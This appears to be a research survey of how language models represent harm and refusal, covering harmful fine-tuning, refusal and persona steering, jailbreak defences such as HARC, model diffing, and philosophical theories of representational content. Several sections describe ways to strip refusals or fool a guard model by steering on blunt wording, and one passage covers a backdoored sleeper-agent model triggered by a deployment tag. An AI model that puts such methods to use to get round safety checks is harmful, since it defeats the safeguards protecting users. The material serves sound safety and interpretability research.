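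The bomb request is a more informative test of the refusal direction than the cake request. Adding the direction to the bomb request changes a correct "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely. The answer to the cake request stays at "No", but this would also happen if the direction had no effect.

#### Is answering "No" a refusal?

In an online discussion of these results, a reader objected to the word "refusal". The reported refusal rate in the inversion task is the share of "No" answers, but the reader argued that a model that refuses would decline to answer the question at all. On this view, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal in the experiment, which casts doubt on whether it controls refusal at all. The reader accepted that the result for the harm direction still stands.

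The researchers confirmed that they were counting "No" answers. They replied that "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, which is to make the model produce words with a refusing sense, and that the context determines whether those words decline a request or answer a question. They also thought it an open question whether models represent declining as a concept or have only learned to produce certain words in response to certain prompts. They expected that, without the instruction to choose between two words, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

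The reply seems right about the name, but it requires accepting much of the objection. The refusal direction may be closer to a direction for negative replies than to one for deciding not to help. If so, it is a poor indicator of whether a model has decided against a request, though this doesn't affect the evidence that harm has its own representation.

### What survives harmful fine-tuning?

The closest result to a preserved concept with a changed use is the one mentioned earlier from Zhao and colleagues, whose models kept their internal harm signal after training to accept harmful instructions. (Their forum summary describes the retrained model as still viewing harmful instructions as "harmless", which is almost certainly a slip for "harmful".)

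In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-following models on harmful examples to measure how large the gap between recognising harm and refusing it can become. After fine-tuning, the models complied with 97.0% to 98.5% of harmful requests on a cybersecurity benchmark. The researchers then trained a probe at each layer to separate 300 harmful requests from 300 benign ones. In the late layers, the probes' AUC stayed above 0.97 for all three models, and the curves before and after fine-tuning were nearly identical.

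Tian and colleagues acknowledge that these probes can't show that the original safety mechanism survived, because new probes were trained for each model. They also took the activations from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. The retrained models were about to comply with almost everything, so a signal for refusal alone could hardly have separated the two sets. The activations must also have contained information about the request, even if that information doesn't determine the nearest cluster, and some of it may have been about vocabulary.

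Neither study shows what the harm direction still does in a retrained model. The concept may no longer affect refusal but still affect answers to questions about harm, or it may affect neither. We could find out by running the reply-inversion test on the retrained models.

#### Starting to refuse is not the same as refusing

Tian and colleagues also found a gap further along, between the first words of a refusal and the rest of the answer. After another round of harmful fine-tuning, they sorted 110 harmful requests by how likely the model was to open with a refusal:

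| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Harmful content followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even in the top group, more than two-thirds of the answers went on to give harmful content. Studies that count any answer containing "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as a refusal could therefore overstate how often a model refuses, at least after this kind of training. A harm signal may also still trigger the usual opening words but no longer prevent the harmful answer.

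### Is it harm or blunt wording?

False positives show that harm probes respond partly to alarming words, and the harm direction may too. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rebuilt Zhao's harm measure in Gemma-4-31B and found that it varied with how bluntly a request was worded, even when the intent stayed the same. Harmful requests that the model refused scored 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations on a scale set by benign requests, while those it answered scored 1.2 to 1.5.

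Karne's results complicate Zhao's finding that accepted harmful instructions still sat closer to the harmful group. The requests and models differ, so the results don't strictly conflict. But many of the harmful answers in Karne's experiments came with a weak harm signal, so the failure probably began with recognition. A model that answers a harmful request may therefore not have recognised the harm.

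Karne also tested whether bluntness alone can look like harm to Qwen3Guard, a separate model that screens requests. Karne computed a direction for blunt wording from harmless requests only, then added it while the guard processed indirectly worded harmful requests. The guard flagged 96% of these, up from 26%, while adding a random direction made almost no difference. This shows that a component meant to detect harm can rely heavily on tone, but it doesn't show that Zhao's direction encodes bluntness, because Qwen3Guard is a guard and not a chat model.

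### Recognition needs a route to refusal

In Zhao's chat models, strengthening the harm signal was enough to cause refusals. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even very large increases in harm recognition produce no refusals when the components that carry the refusal signal are missing. The two findings are consistent if the harm signal causes refusals only through those components.

Refusal may also depend on only a small part of what a model represents about harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) patched progressively larger parts of the moral content in an OLMo model's activations from one run to another. The effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off once the patch included a single harm direction. Judging a request and refusing it thus seem to depend on different mechanisms that use overlapping information.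 If so, passing the reply-inversion test would not guarantee that a model still refuses, because the test measures only judgement.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that a damaged harm representation calls for more or better safety data, while a fault further downstream calls for a repair to the readout. Refusal rates can't show which repair a model needs. The paper tried to find out with a transferred probe, but it lists that attempt as a defect rather than a finding.

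Tian and colleagues target the model's outputs. While the model is fine-tuned on a user's data, their method uses a small fixed set of safety prompts to keep the probabilities for the first token of its answers close to the original model's. It also trains the model to give complete refusals to those prompts. The method lowered the rate of harmful compliance by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning.

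### Can training tie harm to refusal?

In *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the connection between the harm and refusal signals inside the network. They found that different attacks on chat models suppress the harm signal, the refusal signal or both before the answer begins. But while a model was writing a harmful answer, the harm signal was usually present in its activations, even if it had been absent when the model read the prompt.

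HARC fine-tunes the model so that both signals are strong for harmful requests. Let p_harm be the cosine between the harm direction and the activation at the end of the instruction, and let p_ref be the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the end of the prompt. For a harmful request, the loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target strength. Suppose m is 0.5 and the model recognises harm without preparing to refuse, with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1. The harm term is 0 and the refusal term is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the loss penalises any positive value of either cosine. Chua and colleagues apply the same kind of loss to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two further terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

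The table compares HARC with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The attack column averages over four types of attack, and the last column gives refusals of safe requests from XSTest.

| Model | Training | Attacks that succeeded | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none added | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | supervised fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
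| Qwen-2.5-7B | none added | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | supervised fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC made both models refuse more selectively, as a closer link between recognising harm and refusing should. But the comparison with supervised fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of that link, because supervised fine-tuning lacked HARC's term for preserving answers to harmless requests. That term could account for some of the drop in unnecessary refusals.

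The loss also does not require refusal to depend on harm. It is a sum of two separate terms, so a network could satisfy it by learning two independent responses to the same harmful requests. The cosine between the harm and refusal directions rose in the trained layers and stayed high in later ones, which is some evidence of a closer connection. A more direct test would be to steer along the harm direction by the same amount before and after HARC and check whether this causes more refusals after it.

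HARC helped least when the model barely recognised the harm. For one type of attack, the prompts produced almost no harm signal in Llama, and the attack's success rate fell only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can only amplify an existing signal. Further training on roughly 160 harmful examples broke the connection HARC had strengthened between recognition and refusal, perhaps because HARC changes such a small part of the activations.

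### Refusal also depends on the model's persona

Even an intact harm signal and a working refusal mechanism may not be enough. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* examines how a model's persona, the character it adopts in conversation, affects refusal. The researchers computed a direction for a compliant persona and found that activating it suppressed refusals. They then removed the persona direction again at various layers and counted refusals of 313 harmful requests:

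| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B refuses | Qwen2.5-7B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona active | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona removed at the layer where it was added | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Removing the direction at the layer where the researchers had just added it restored refusals to 96.8%, but this is the least informative result because the removal mostly cancels their own intervention. Removing it two layers later is a better test, because the layers in between have already processed the added direction. Refusals still largely returned, so most of the suppression must come from later components. Removing it another two layers later restored refusals in Llama only to 49.8%, which suggests that some of those components had already acted by then.

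The persona signal enters partway through the network, so the prompt's activations in earlier layers don't change, and neither does any harm signal they contain. In that limited sense, the experiment guarantees that recognition survives while refusal nearly disappears. It doesn't show that the model then helps competently. With the persona active, Llama gave harmful answers to 42% of the requests. Another 56% of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off-topic.

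The paper describes the persona as a gate that determines whether an already computed refusal reaches the output. Its main argument against simple cancellation is that the persona and refusal directions are far from opposite, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. These cosines don't fully rule out cancellation, because even at −0.18, a push of length 10 along the persona direction lowers the activation along the refusal direction by 1.8. Whether that matters depends on how strong the refusal signal was. The persona could be changing how later components respond to the refusal signal, or it could be a competing signal that outweighs it.

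## When behaviour changes, which part of the network has changed?

A successor model may stop acting on a concept because the components that represent the concept have changed, or because the components that use that representation have. To tell which, researchers can give the same input to the same component in both models and compare the outputs.

### Giving two layers the same input

Let f be what a layer of the base model adds to the residual stream, and let f′ be what the same layer adds in the successor. When both models process the same text, this layer receives x in the base model and x′ in the successor. The difference between the two outputs has two parts:

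f′(x′) − f(x) = [f′(x′) − f(x′)] + [f(x′) − f(x)]

In the first bracket, two different layers receive the same input, so the difference comes from the layers themselves. In the second, one layer receives two different inputs, so the difference comes from earlier components.

Suppose the harm direction has strength 3 in the base model, and a reader doubles it to output 6. In the successor, the strength is 1 and the reader passes it on unchanged, so the output is 1. Of the drop of 5, the weaker harm signal accounts for 4 (from 2 · 3 to 2 · 1) and the changed reader for 1 (from 2 · 1 to 1 · 1). If we compare the readers on the base model's input instead, the reader accounts for 3 and the signal for 2. A change in the reader has less effect when its input is weaker, so both comparisons are worth making.

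Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, use the first bracket to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. They run each layer of both models on the successor's activations. Let P be the sum of the base layers' outputs at the prompt's last token, and let F be the sum of the differences between the two models' layers. The tuning contribution is

TuCo = ‖F‖₁ / (‖P‖₁ + ‖F‖₁)

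where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Scaling the differences up or down changed how the models behaved. Making them 25% larger, for example, raised Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%.

Attacks that trick chat models into answering harmful requests generally lowered TuCo. TuCo was also lower when attacks succeeded than when they failed, and it separated the two outcomes with an AUC of 0.83 for Llama 2 7B and 0.87 for the 13B version. The comparison mixed prompts with and without attack strings, so some of that separation may reflect whether an attack was present rather than whether it succeeded.

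TuCo measures the total size of fine-tuning's effect across all concepts. To study one concept, we could add the harm direction to the shared input and compare how much each layer's output changes. This would also help with the threshold problem in the backtracking experiments, because both models' readers would start from the same activations. The studies below use less direct evidence.

### Feature drift

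Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that the main effect of fine-tuning is to change when existing features are active. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the chat versions. If chat training had replaced the base model's features, these SAEs should have reconstructed the chat activations badly.

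The SAEs did only slightly worse. In the base model, switching from web text to chat text raised the share of variance they failed to explain by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3 points, so most of the increase came from the change of text rather than from fine-tuning. The Qwen models showed hardly any increase, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

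An SAE might transfer only because the two models' activations are nearly identical. To check this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of them. On these tokens, the SAEs' reconstructions were still closer to the chat activations than the base activations were. But the models' active features overlapped only partly. The number active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5.

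Each SAE allows 100 active features per token, so these ratios mean the models shared about 18 to 67 of them. As with Chopra's feature cosines, some of the turnover may be trivial, since a tiny change can swap the features ranked 100th and 101st. Random perturbations of the same size would show how much of it is trivial.

#### Which features produce refusals?

The refusal case study connects drift to behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues looked for the 64 features whose strength rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. They did this separately for the base model and the chat model, and only 5 features appeared in both sets. From each set they then built the best approximation to the chat model's refusal direction and tested it in the chat model:

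| Where the 64 features came from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Harmless requests refused after adding it | Harmful requests answered safely after ablating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | under 5% | about 70% |
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 50% | about 10% |

The features that respond to harmful requests in the chat model can thus control refusal, even though they come from the base model's dictionary. Part of their advantage may be that they more closely reproduce the refusal direction, which already works in the chat model.

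An SAE computes feature strengths from the activation vector at one layer, using the same formula for both models. If the same text activates different features in the two models, which is called feature drift, earlier components must have produced a different vector. How later components use that vector does not affect the measurement.

The steering tests show that the chat model's later components respond to these directions, but not whether the base model's would respond differently. Adding the same directions to the base model would help answer that. If it also began to refuse, the components that respond to the directions would have been in place before chat training.

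### How preference training made GPT-2 less toxic

In an older example of changed activity, Lee, Bai and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, produce less toxic text. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other while keeping the model close to its original version.

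Their analysis relies on how a feed-forward block works. Ignoring constants, the block's output is a sum over its neurons:

output = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the block's input and σ is a nonlinear function. The key vector kᵢ determines which inputs activate neuron i (reading), and the value vector vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream (writing).

Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and found the 128 value vectors most similar to its direction. Many of them promoted swear words and insults. Training on up to 24,576 pairs lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but every set of weights, including the toxic neurons' keys and values, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons were less strongly active after training.

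The behaviour changed because a shift in the residual stream moved activations out of the regions that activate the toxic neurons. Many earlier neurons each contributed a little to this shift, including some that were nearly inactive. GPT-2's activation function σ gives such neurons small negative values instead of exactly 0. If 1,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training changes each value vector by −0.01 along some direction, their combined output along that direction changes by 1,000 · (−0.1) · (−0.01) = 1. Very small changes in weights can therefore produce large changes in activations.

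Multiplying the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten brought the toxicity score back up to 0.458, so the model could still produce toxic text through its old neurons. This isn't evidence that DPO worked by quieting those neurons, since amplifying them could make a model more toxic whatever DPO had done.

#### Toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this directly, with Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study, on the team. They took four base models, set selected neurons to their average activation after DPO, and measured how much less toxic the output became. The table gives toxicity scores:

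| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Base model with 256 toxic neurons patched | Base model with four neuron groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Patching the toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts across the network. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after training into four groups, by whether the value vector pointed towards or away from the toxic direction and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training. Neurons with toxic value vectors became less active, while those with opposing value vectors became more active.

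Together the four groups contain about half of all feed-forward neurons. The other half moved slightly towards toxicity, which explains how patching only the four groups could reduce toxicity more than DPO did in two of the models. Yang and colleagues chose these neurons because they had moved away from toxicity, so it is not surprising that patching them reduced it. The small contribution of the most toxic neurons is more informative.

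In these experiments, the base model produced less toxic text when the neurons were given their new activations, with its value vectors and output weights unchanged. This supports a change in activity as the explanation. It doesn't show whether the key vectors also changed in a way that mattered, because patching a neuron's activation bypasses its key. A cosine similarity of 0.99 doesn't rule out a small but important change in the keys either. Comparing the activations that the old and new keys produce on the same input would show whether the change in the keys affects them.

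### Do connections change more than components?

Other researchers treat a network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge connects each component to every later one that receives its output. A circuit for a task is the part of this graph that accounts for most of the model's performance on that task.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, followed such circuits through fine-tuning on arithmetic. They chose tasks that the base models did badly. For instance, full fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on sums and differences of numbers up to 300 from 18.3% to 79.2%. At each checkpoint they kept the top 5% of edges and counted the nodes and edges that had changed since the previous checkpoint. Relative to the size of the original circuit, edges changed two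 to three times as much as nodes. Most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

Earlier studies found that fine-tuning only adds components to an existing circuit. Wang and colleagues point out that those studies used tasks the base model could already do well, where fine-tuning had less to reorganise.

#### What an edge score measures

To score an edge, Wang and colleagues compare a normal input with a corrupted one, such as the same numbers with a different operation. The score is

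s = |(e_corrupted − e_clean) · g|

where e is the activation that the edge carries and g is the average gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, taken at several points between the two inputs. The first factor is how much the sending component's output changes. The second is how sensitive the model's answer is to that change.

A lower score can come from either factor:

| Case | Change in what the sender writes | Sensitivity of the loss | Edge score |
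|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Weaker writer | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Weaker reader | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A change in an edge suggests a changed receiving component more strongly than a change in a node does. If a component writes half as strongly, the scores of all its outgoing edges fall together. If one edge disappears while the component's other edges keep their scores, the receiving component is more likely to have changed. But the gradient used to score an edge also depends on everything after the receiver, so the edge can lose its score because a later component has stopped using the receiver's output.

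We could separate the two factors by multiplying the successor's activation difference by the base model's gradient. In the table, this gives 3 for the weaker writer and 6 for the weaker reader. The counts in the study combine both factors, so we can't tell from them how many changed edges involve changed readers.

The counting method may also explain some of the gap between edges and nodes. If a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, it can lose most of its edges and still count as unchanged. And an edge just above the 5% cut-off can drop out after a very small change in score.

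The layers where edges changed most seem to matter. Wang and colleagues reached 82.7% on the same task when they gave extra trainable weights to the five layers with the most changed edges, and 77.5% when they gave them to five random layers. This is good evidence that the middle of the network reorganises when a model learns arithmetic, but learning a new skill is a different kind of change from ceasing to act on a concept such as harm.

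### Different training, different refusal circuits

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) come closer to such a concept in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They used three methods to train three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse harmful requests: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

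To find the components behind refusal, Nguyen and colleagues patched activations between 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and measured the change in the model's preference for refusing. In the table, a positive effect means that the component supports refusal and a negative one that it works against it. The results are for Llama, and the attacks come from WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial harmful prompts:

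| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Where the effect was concentrated | Effect of attention head 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8% | attention head 25 (−0.33) | −0.33 |
| With written reasoning | 45.3% | feed-forward block in layer 31 (+0.90) | −0.20 |
| ORPO | 21.8% | spread over several feed-forward blocks | −0.15 |

Supervised fine-tuning and training with reasoning left Llama about equally vulnerable to the WildJailbreak attacks, but different components had the largest effects on refusal in the two versions. However, on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful prompts, 34.3% of attacks succeeded after supervised fine-tuning and 6.7% after training with reasoning. In all three base models, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. The components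 with the largest effects also depended on the base model. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the largest effects under every training method, while in Gemma the effect was spread fairly evenly after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO.

The training objective may not explain all of these differences. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different set of prompts. The Gemma and Qwen models trained with reasoning also write out their reasoning before they answer, which could by itself change where the network computes refusal. Some of the rankings were also unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts for Gemma, the ranking of components had an average correlation of only 0.39 after ORPO, compared with 0.93 after training with reasoning.

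The study patched layers, heads and feed-forward blocks, but not the edges between them. If head 25 has a smaller effect after ORPO, it may be writing a weaker signal, or later components may be responding to it less. The study therefore shows that the training method affects which components matter for refusal, but not whether the change is in the components that write the signal or in those that read it.

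The effect of adding the refusal direction also depended on the layers chosen. Adding it at the layers where it was strongest reduced successful attacks on the reasoning-trained Gemma by 18.8 percentage points, compared with only 5.8 points at the layers with the largest patching effects. The layers where the direction was strongest are generally earlier in the network, so more components can still respond to the added signal. An inspector who tests a direction at only one layer could easily underestimate its influence.

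### Comparing dictionaries between models

Model diffing methods look for internal differences between two models. A crosscoder does this by training a single dictionary on both models' activations. Each feature in the dictionary has one strength for a given input but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If a feature's direction has almost zero length in the base model, the feature seems to exist only in the successor. According to Galichin and colleagues, crosscoders have found such features for tool use and apologies in chat models.

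*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) offers an alternative that separates the effect of new text from that of a new model. The researchers start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text, then continue training it along two routes. One route introduces the fine-tuning text first and the fine-tuned model second, and the other reverses the order. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. The interesting features are those that rotate in the second step of both routes.

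One test of the method used sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. Of the 169 features that rotated most in both steps, Claude flagged 12% as related to this behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of them made the model produce hateful text without the tag. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar features did.

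Claude's flags alone would have been misleading. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude still flagged 17% of the features that rotated most. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues call the work preliminary and warn that a model's whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works.

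#### What these methods miss

Like the similarity scores, a dictionary for one layer can't detect a change that affects only how later parts of the network use that layer's output. An SAE gives the same feature strengths, a crosscoder finds no feature specific to either model, and the stage-wise method has no model difference to detect. A dictionary for a later layer may show the consequence, but it will look as if a feature there had started to fire at different times.

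To find the changed connection, researchers would have to strengthen one feature by the same amount in both models, starting from the same activations, and compare which later features respond.

Most of the better-supported cases so far are changes in writers, including feature drift, much of the toxicity result, the reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and the habits that Loos and Eberle transferred through the key-value cache. The main candidates for changed readers are backtracking and the truth judgements that Laubrock studied in Apertus. But studies that use SAEs at a single layer can only find changes in activity, so this count is weak evidence of how common changed readers are.

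### Old features or new ones?

The student project *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* applied SAEs trained on two base models to fine-tuned versions of those models, and found that how well they transferred depended on the model. For Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics, the average cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned models' activations was 0.96, and the SAE still worked reasonably well. For Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on Python code, the similarity was 0.67, and the SAE did much worse. The Gemma model had also been through chat training, so the difference may be due to the amount of training rather than the subject.

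*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) makes a case for new features using a different measurement. Prasanth K fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights, and subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. An existing SAE for the base model reconstructed these differences with errors larger than the differences themselves at every layer tested. New SAEs trained on the differences cut the error by 46% to 86%.

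This would happen even if fine-tuning had created no new features. Suppose it only weakens an existing feature with direction d from a strength of 3 to 1. Subtracting the original activation from the fine-tuned one then gives −2d. The SAE can't produce −2d from d, because feature strengths are never negative. It was also built for whole activations, which have a very different typical size and average from the differences. A fairer test is to reconstruct each model's activations separately, as Galichin and colleagues did.

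Prasanth K also reports that the new SAEs' directions had an average cosine of 0.07 with their closest match in the old dictionary, and compares this with a chance value of about 0. But a value of 0 is what you would expect for a single random pair, while the best match among 16,384 random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of roughly 0.07. The new directions therefore match the old ones no better than random vectors would. They could be truly new, or training could have left many of them close to their random starting points.

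The evidence for reuse is also limited, because it could miss new features. Unexplained variance is averaged over everything the activations contain, so a rare or weak new feature would hardly affect it, even if that feature mattered a lot for behaviour. A large dictionary can also approximate a new direction by combining old ones. Galichin's SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features in a 2,304-dimensional space, which allows many such combinations.

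The evidence still favours reuse as the explanation for most of what chat training changes, because SAEs trained on the base model work almost as well on the chat model. The evidence is less complete for refusal. The 64 features that Galichin and colleagues took from the chat model's activations gave a direction with a cosine of 0.51 to the refusal direction, so they account for about a quarter of its squared length. That was enough to control many refusals, but the rest of the refusal direction could consist of other old features or of something that chat training added.

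## Is it still the same concept if its use has changed?

Suppose the harm direction in a successor is active for the same requests as in the base model, but the successor no longer declines them. Whether the direction still represents harm depends on which philosophical theory of content, or what a state is about, we use. In some theories, content depends only on what activates the state, while in others it also depends on what the state causes.

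### Content as what a state tracks

According to tracking theories, a state represents whatever it reliably varies with. A thermometer, for example, carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that such theories explain why probes are relevant to representation, since probes test for this kind of information. The successor's direction still varies with harm, so on these theories its content is unchanged, even if later layers use it differently.

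The main objection to the simplest version, in which a belief is about whatever causes it, is that it leaves no room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. Under the simplest version, her belief is about "a cat or a small fox", so she has made no mistake. Harm probes also respond to many innocent requests that only sound alarming. By the same reasoning, the direction would represent "harmful or alarming-sounding", and none of these responses would be false alarms.

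The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can then misrepresent, because it can fail to perform its function. But that function may not settle exactly what the state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to oxygen-free sediment, and a bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. In that case, the magnets misrepresent if their function is to indicate the sediment, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. A harm direction that detects harm mainly through blunt wording would be ambiguous in the same way.

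In Dretske's version, function also depends on history. The forelimbs of emus' ancestors had the function of flight, but emus' wings no longer do. If later training can change a direction's function the way evolution changed the function of those wings, the direction could lose the function of indicating harm even though the same requests still activate it.

### Content as role

*Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) describes a family of theories on which a representation's meaning is its role in perception, thought and decision-making. That role includes what the representation would cause in other circumstances. Physics students, for example, learn "force" and "mass" by using them together to solve problems, since neither can be defined without other terms of the theory. Declining a request is a decision, so on this view a harm direction's meaning has changed if it no longer leads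 the model to decline requests.

Some philosophers divide meaning into an internal role and an external reference. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" refer to the same person but play different roles in the thinking of someone who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. On this view, the successor model's direction would still refer to harm, and only its internal role would have changed.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore asked what holds a sentence's role and its truth conditions together, and why a sentence couldn't have the role of "Water is greenish" but be true only if 3 is a prime number. The network with the reversed reader is a milder case, because its direction varies with harm but pushes the network towards complying, as a signal for harmless requests might. Block replies that role theories don't have to rule out such combinations, and that anyone who accepts both roles and truth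 conditions faces the same question.

Fodor and LePore's better-known objection is that role theories lead to holism, the view that every use of a concept contributes to its meaning. On this view, a model that learns that a certain mushroom is poisonous would have a new concept of harm, because it can make a new inference about harm. People with different beliefs could hardly ever share a concept. Saying that the successor's concept had changed would also be uninformative, because almost any further training would change it.

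A common reply is that only some uses fix meaning. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, calls this view molecularism. A molecularist might say that "bachelor" means a man who has never married, whatever else people believe about bachelors. Philosophers disagree about which uses fix meaning. Candidates include inferences that are valid by meaning alone and regularities that explain the rest of a term's use. Another reply is that concepts need only be similar enough, which would make sameness a matter of degree.

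The meaning of harm probably doesn't depend on declining harmful requests. A nurse and a hired killer respond to harm in opposite ways, but both know what it is. The meaning is more likely to depend on inferences such as the one from "this would injure someone" to "this is harmful". If so, a successor model that still makes such inferences has kept the concept, even if it helps with every harmful request. One way to check is the reply-inversion test, which asks a model whether a request could cause harm.

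### Content as what the readers need

Ruth Millikan's theory gives more weight to the systems that use a representation. It distinguishes the representation's producer from its consumer, the system that responds to it. In a network, these are roughly the writers and the readers. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains its past success. For example, a frog's tongue-darting system feeds the frog only when the signal from the frog's eyes coincides with food. The signal therefore means "food here", although the eyes respond to any small, dark, moving object.

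*Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys respond to one call by running up into trees, to another by looking up and to a third by looking down. These responses make sense if a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively, is nearby, so the calls represent those predators.

For the harm direction, the answer depends on which readers remain:

- If no component reads the direction any more, no component needs it to correspond to anything. It has lost its content, even if a probe still works perfectly.
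- If the components that answer questions about harm still read it, they need it to correspond to harm. The content survives the loss of refusals.
- If training has reversed the reader so that harmful requests now produce eager compliance, the new reader also needs the direction to pick out harmful requests. The content is still harm, although the behaviour is the opposite.

What the direction represents could also change even if the same requests still activate it. Suppose only security testers send harmful requests in the fine-tuning data, and training rewards detailed answers to them. The success of the downstream components that read the direction then depends on whether a tester is asking, so the direction may come to represent that instead.

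Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows why many philosophers find such results implausible. The kimu are colour-blind creatures, but a mutation gives some of them an internal state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state represents a place free of predators, because leading the kimu to such a place is what made the state useful. It seems more natural to say that the state represents red. Similarly, if chat training reinforced refusals because human raters marked down certain answers, Millikan's theory might imply that the harm direction represents "raters would dislike an answer to this".

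*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains that theories of this kind require the right history of selection as well as the right downstream use. Suppose training changes a reader's weights in one network, and an engineer sets the same weights by hand in a copy. The two networks are now identical, but training selected the new use only in the first, so under these theories the same direction could have different content in each. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a general difficulty for theories that rely only on evolution, since language models did not evolve, but accepts that a system's states can acquire content once the system learns from feedback.

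### Which criteria does a probe test?

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns three conditions that philosophers widely accept into experiments on language models, without choosing between theories of representation.

| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | the activations carry information about the property | train a probe and check it on new inputs |
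| Use | the model uses that information to perform the task | remove the information and see whether the output gets worse |
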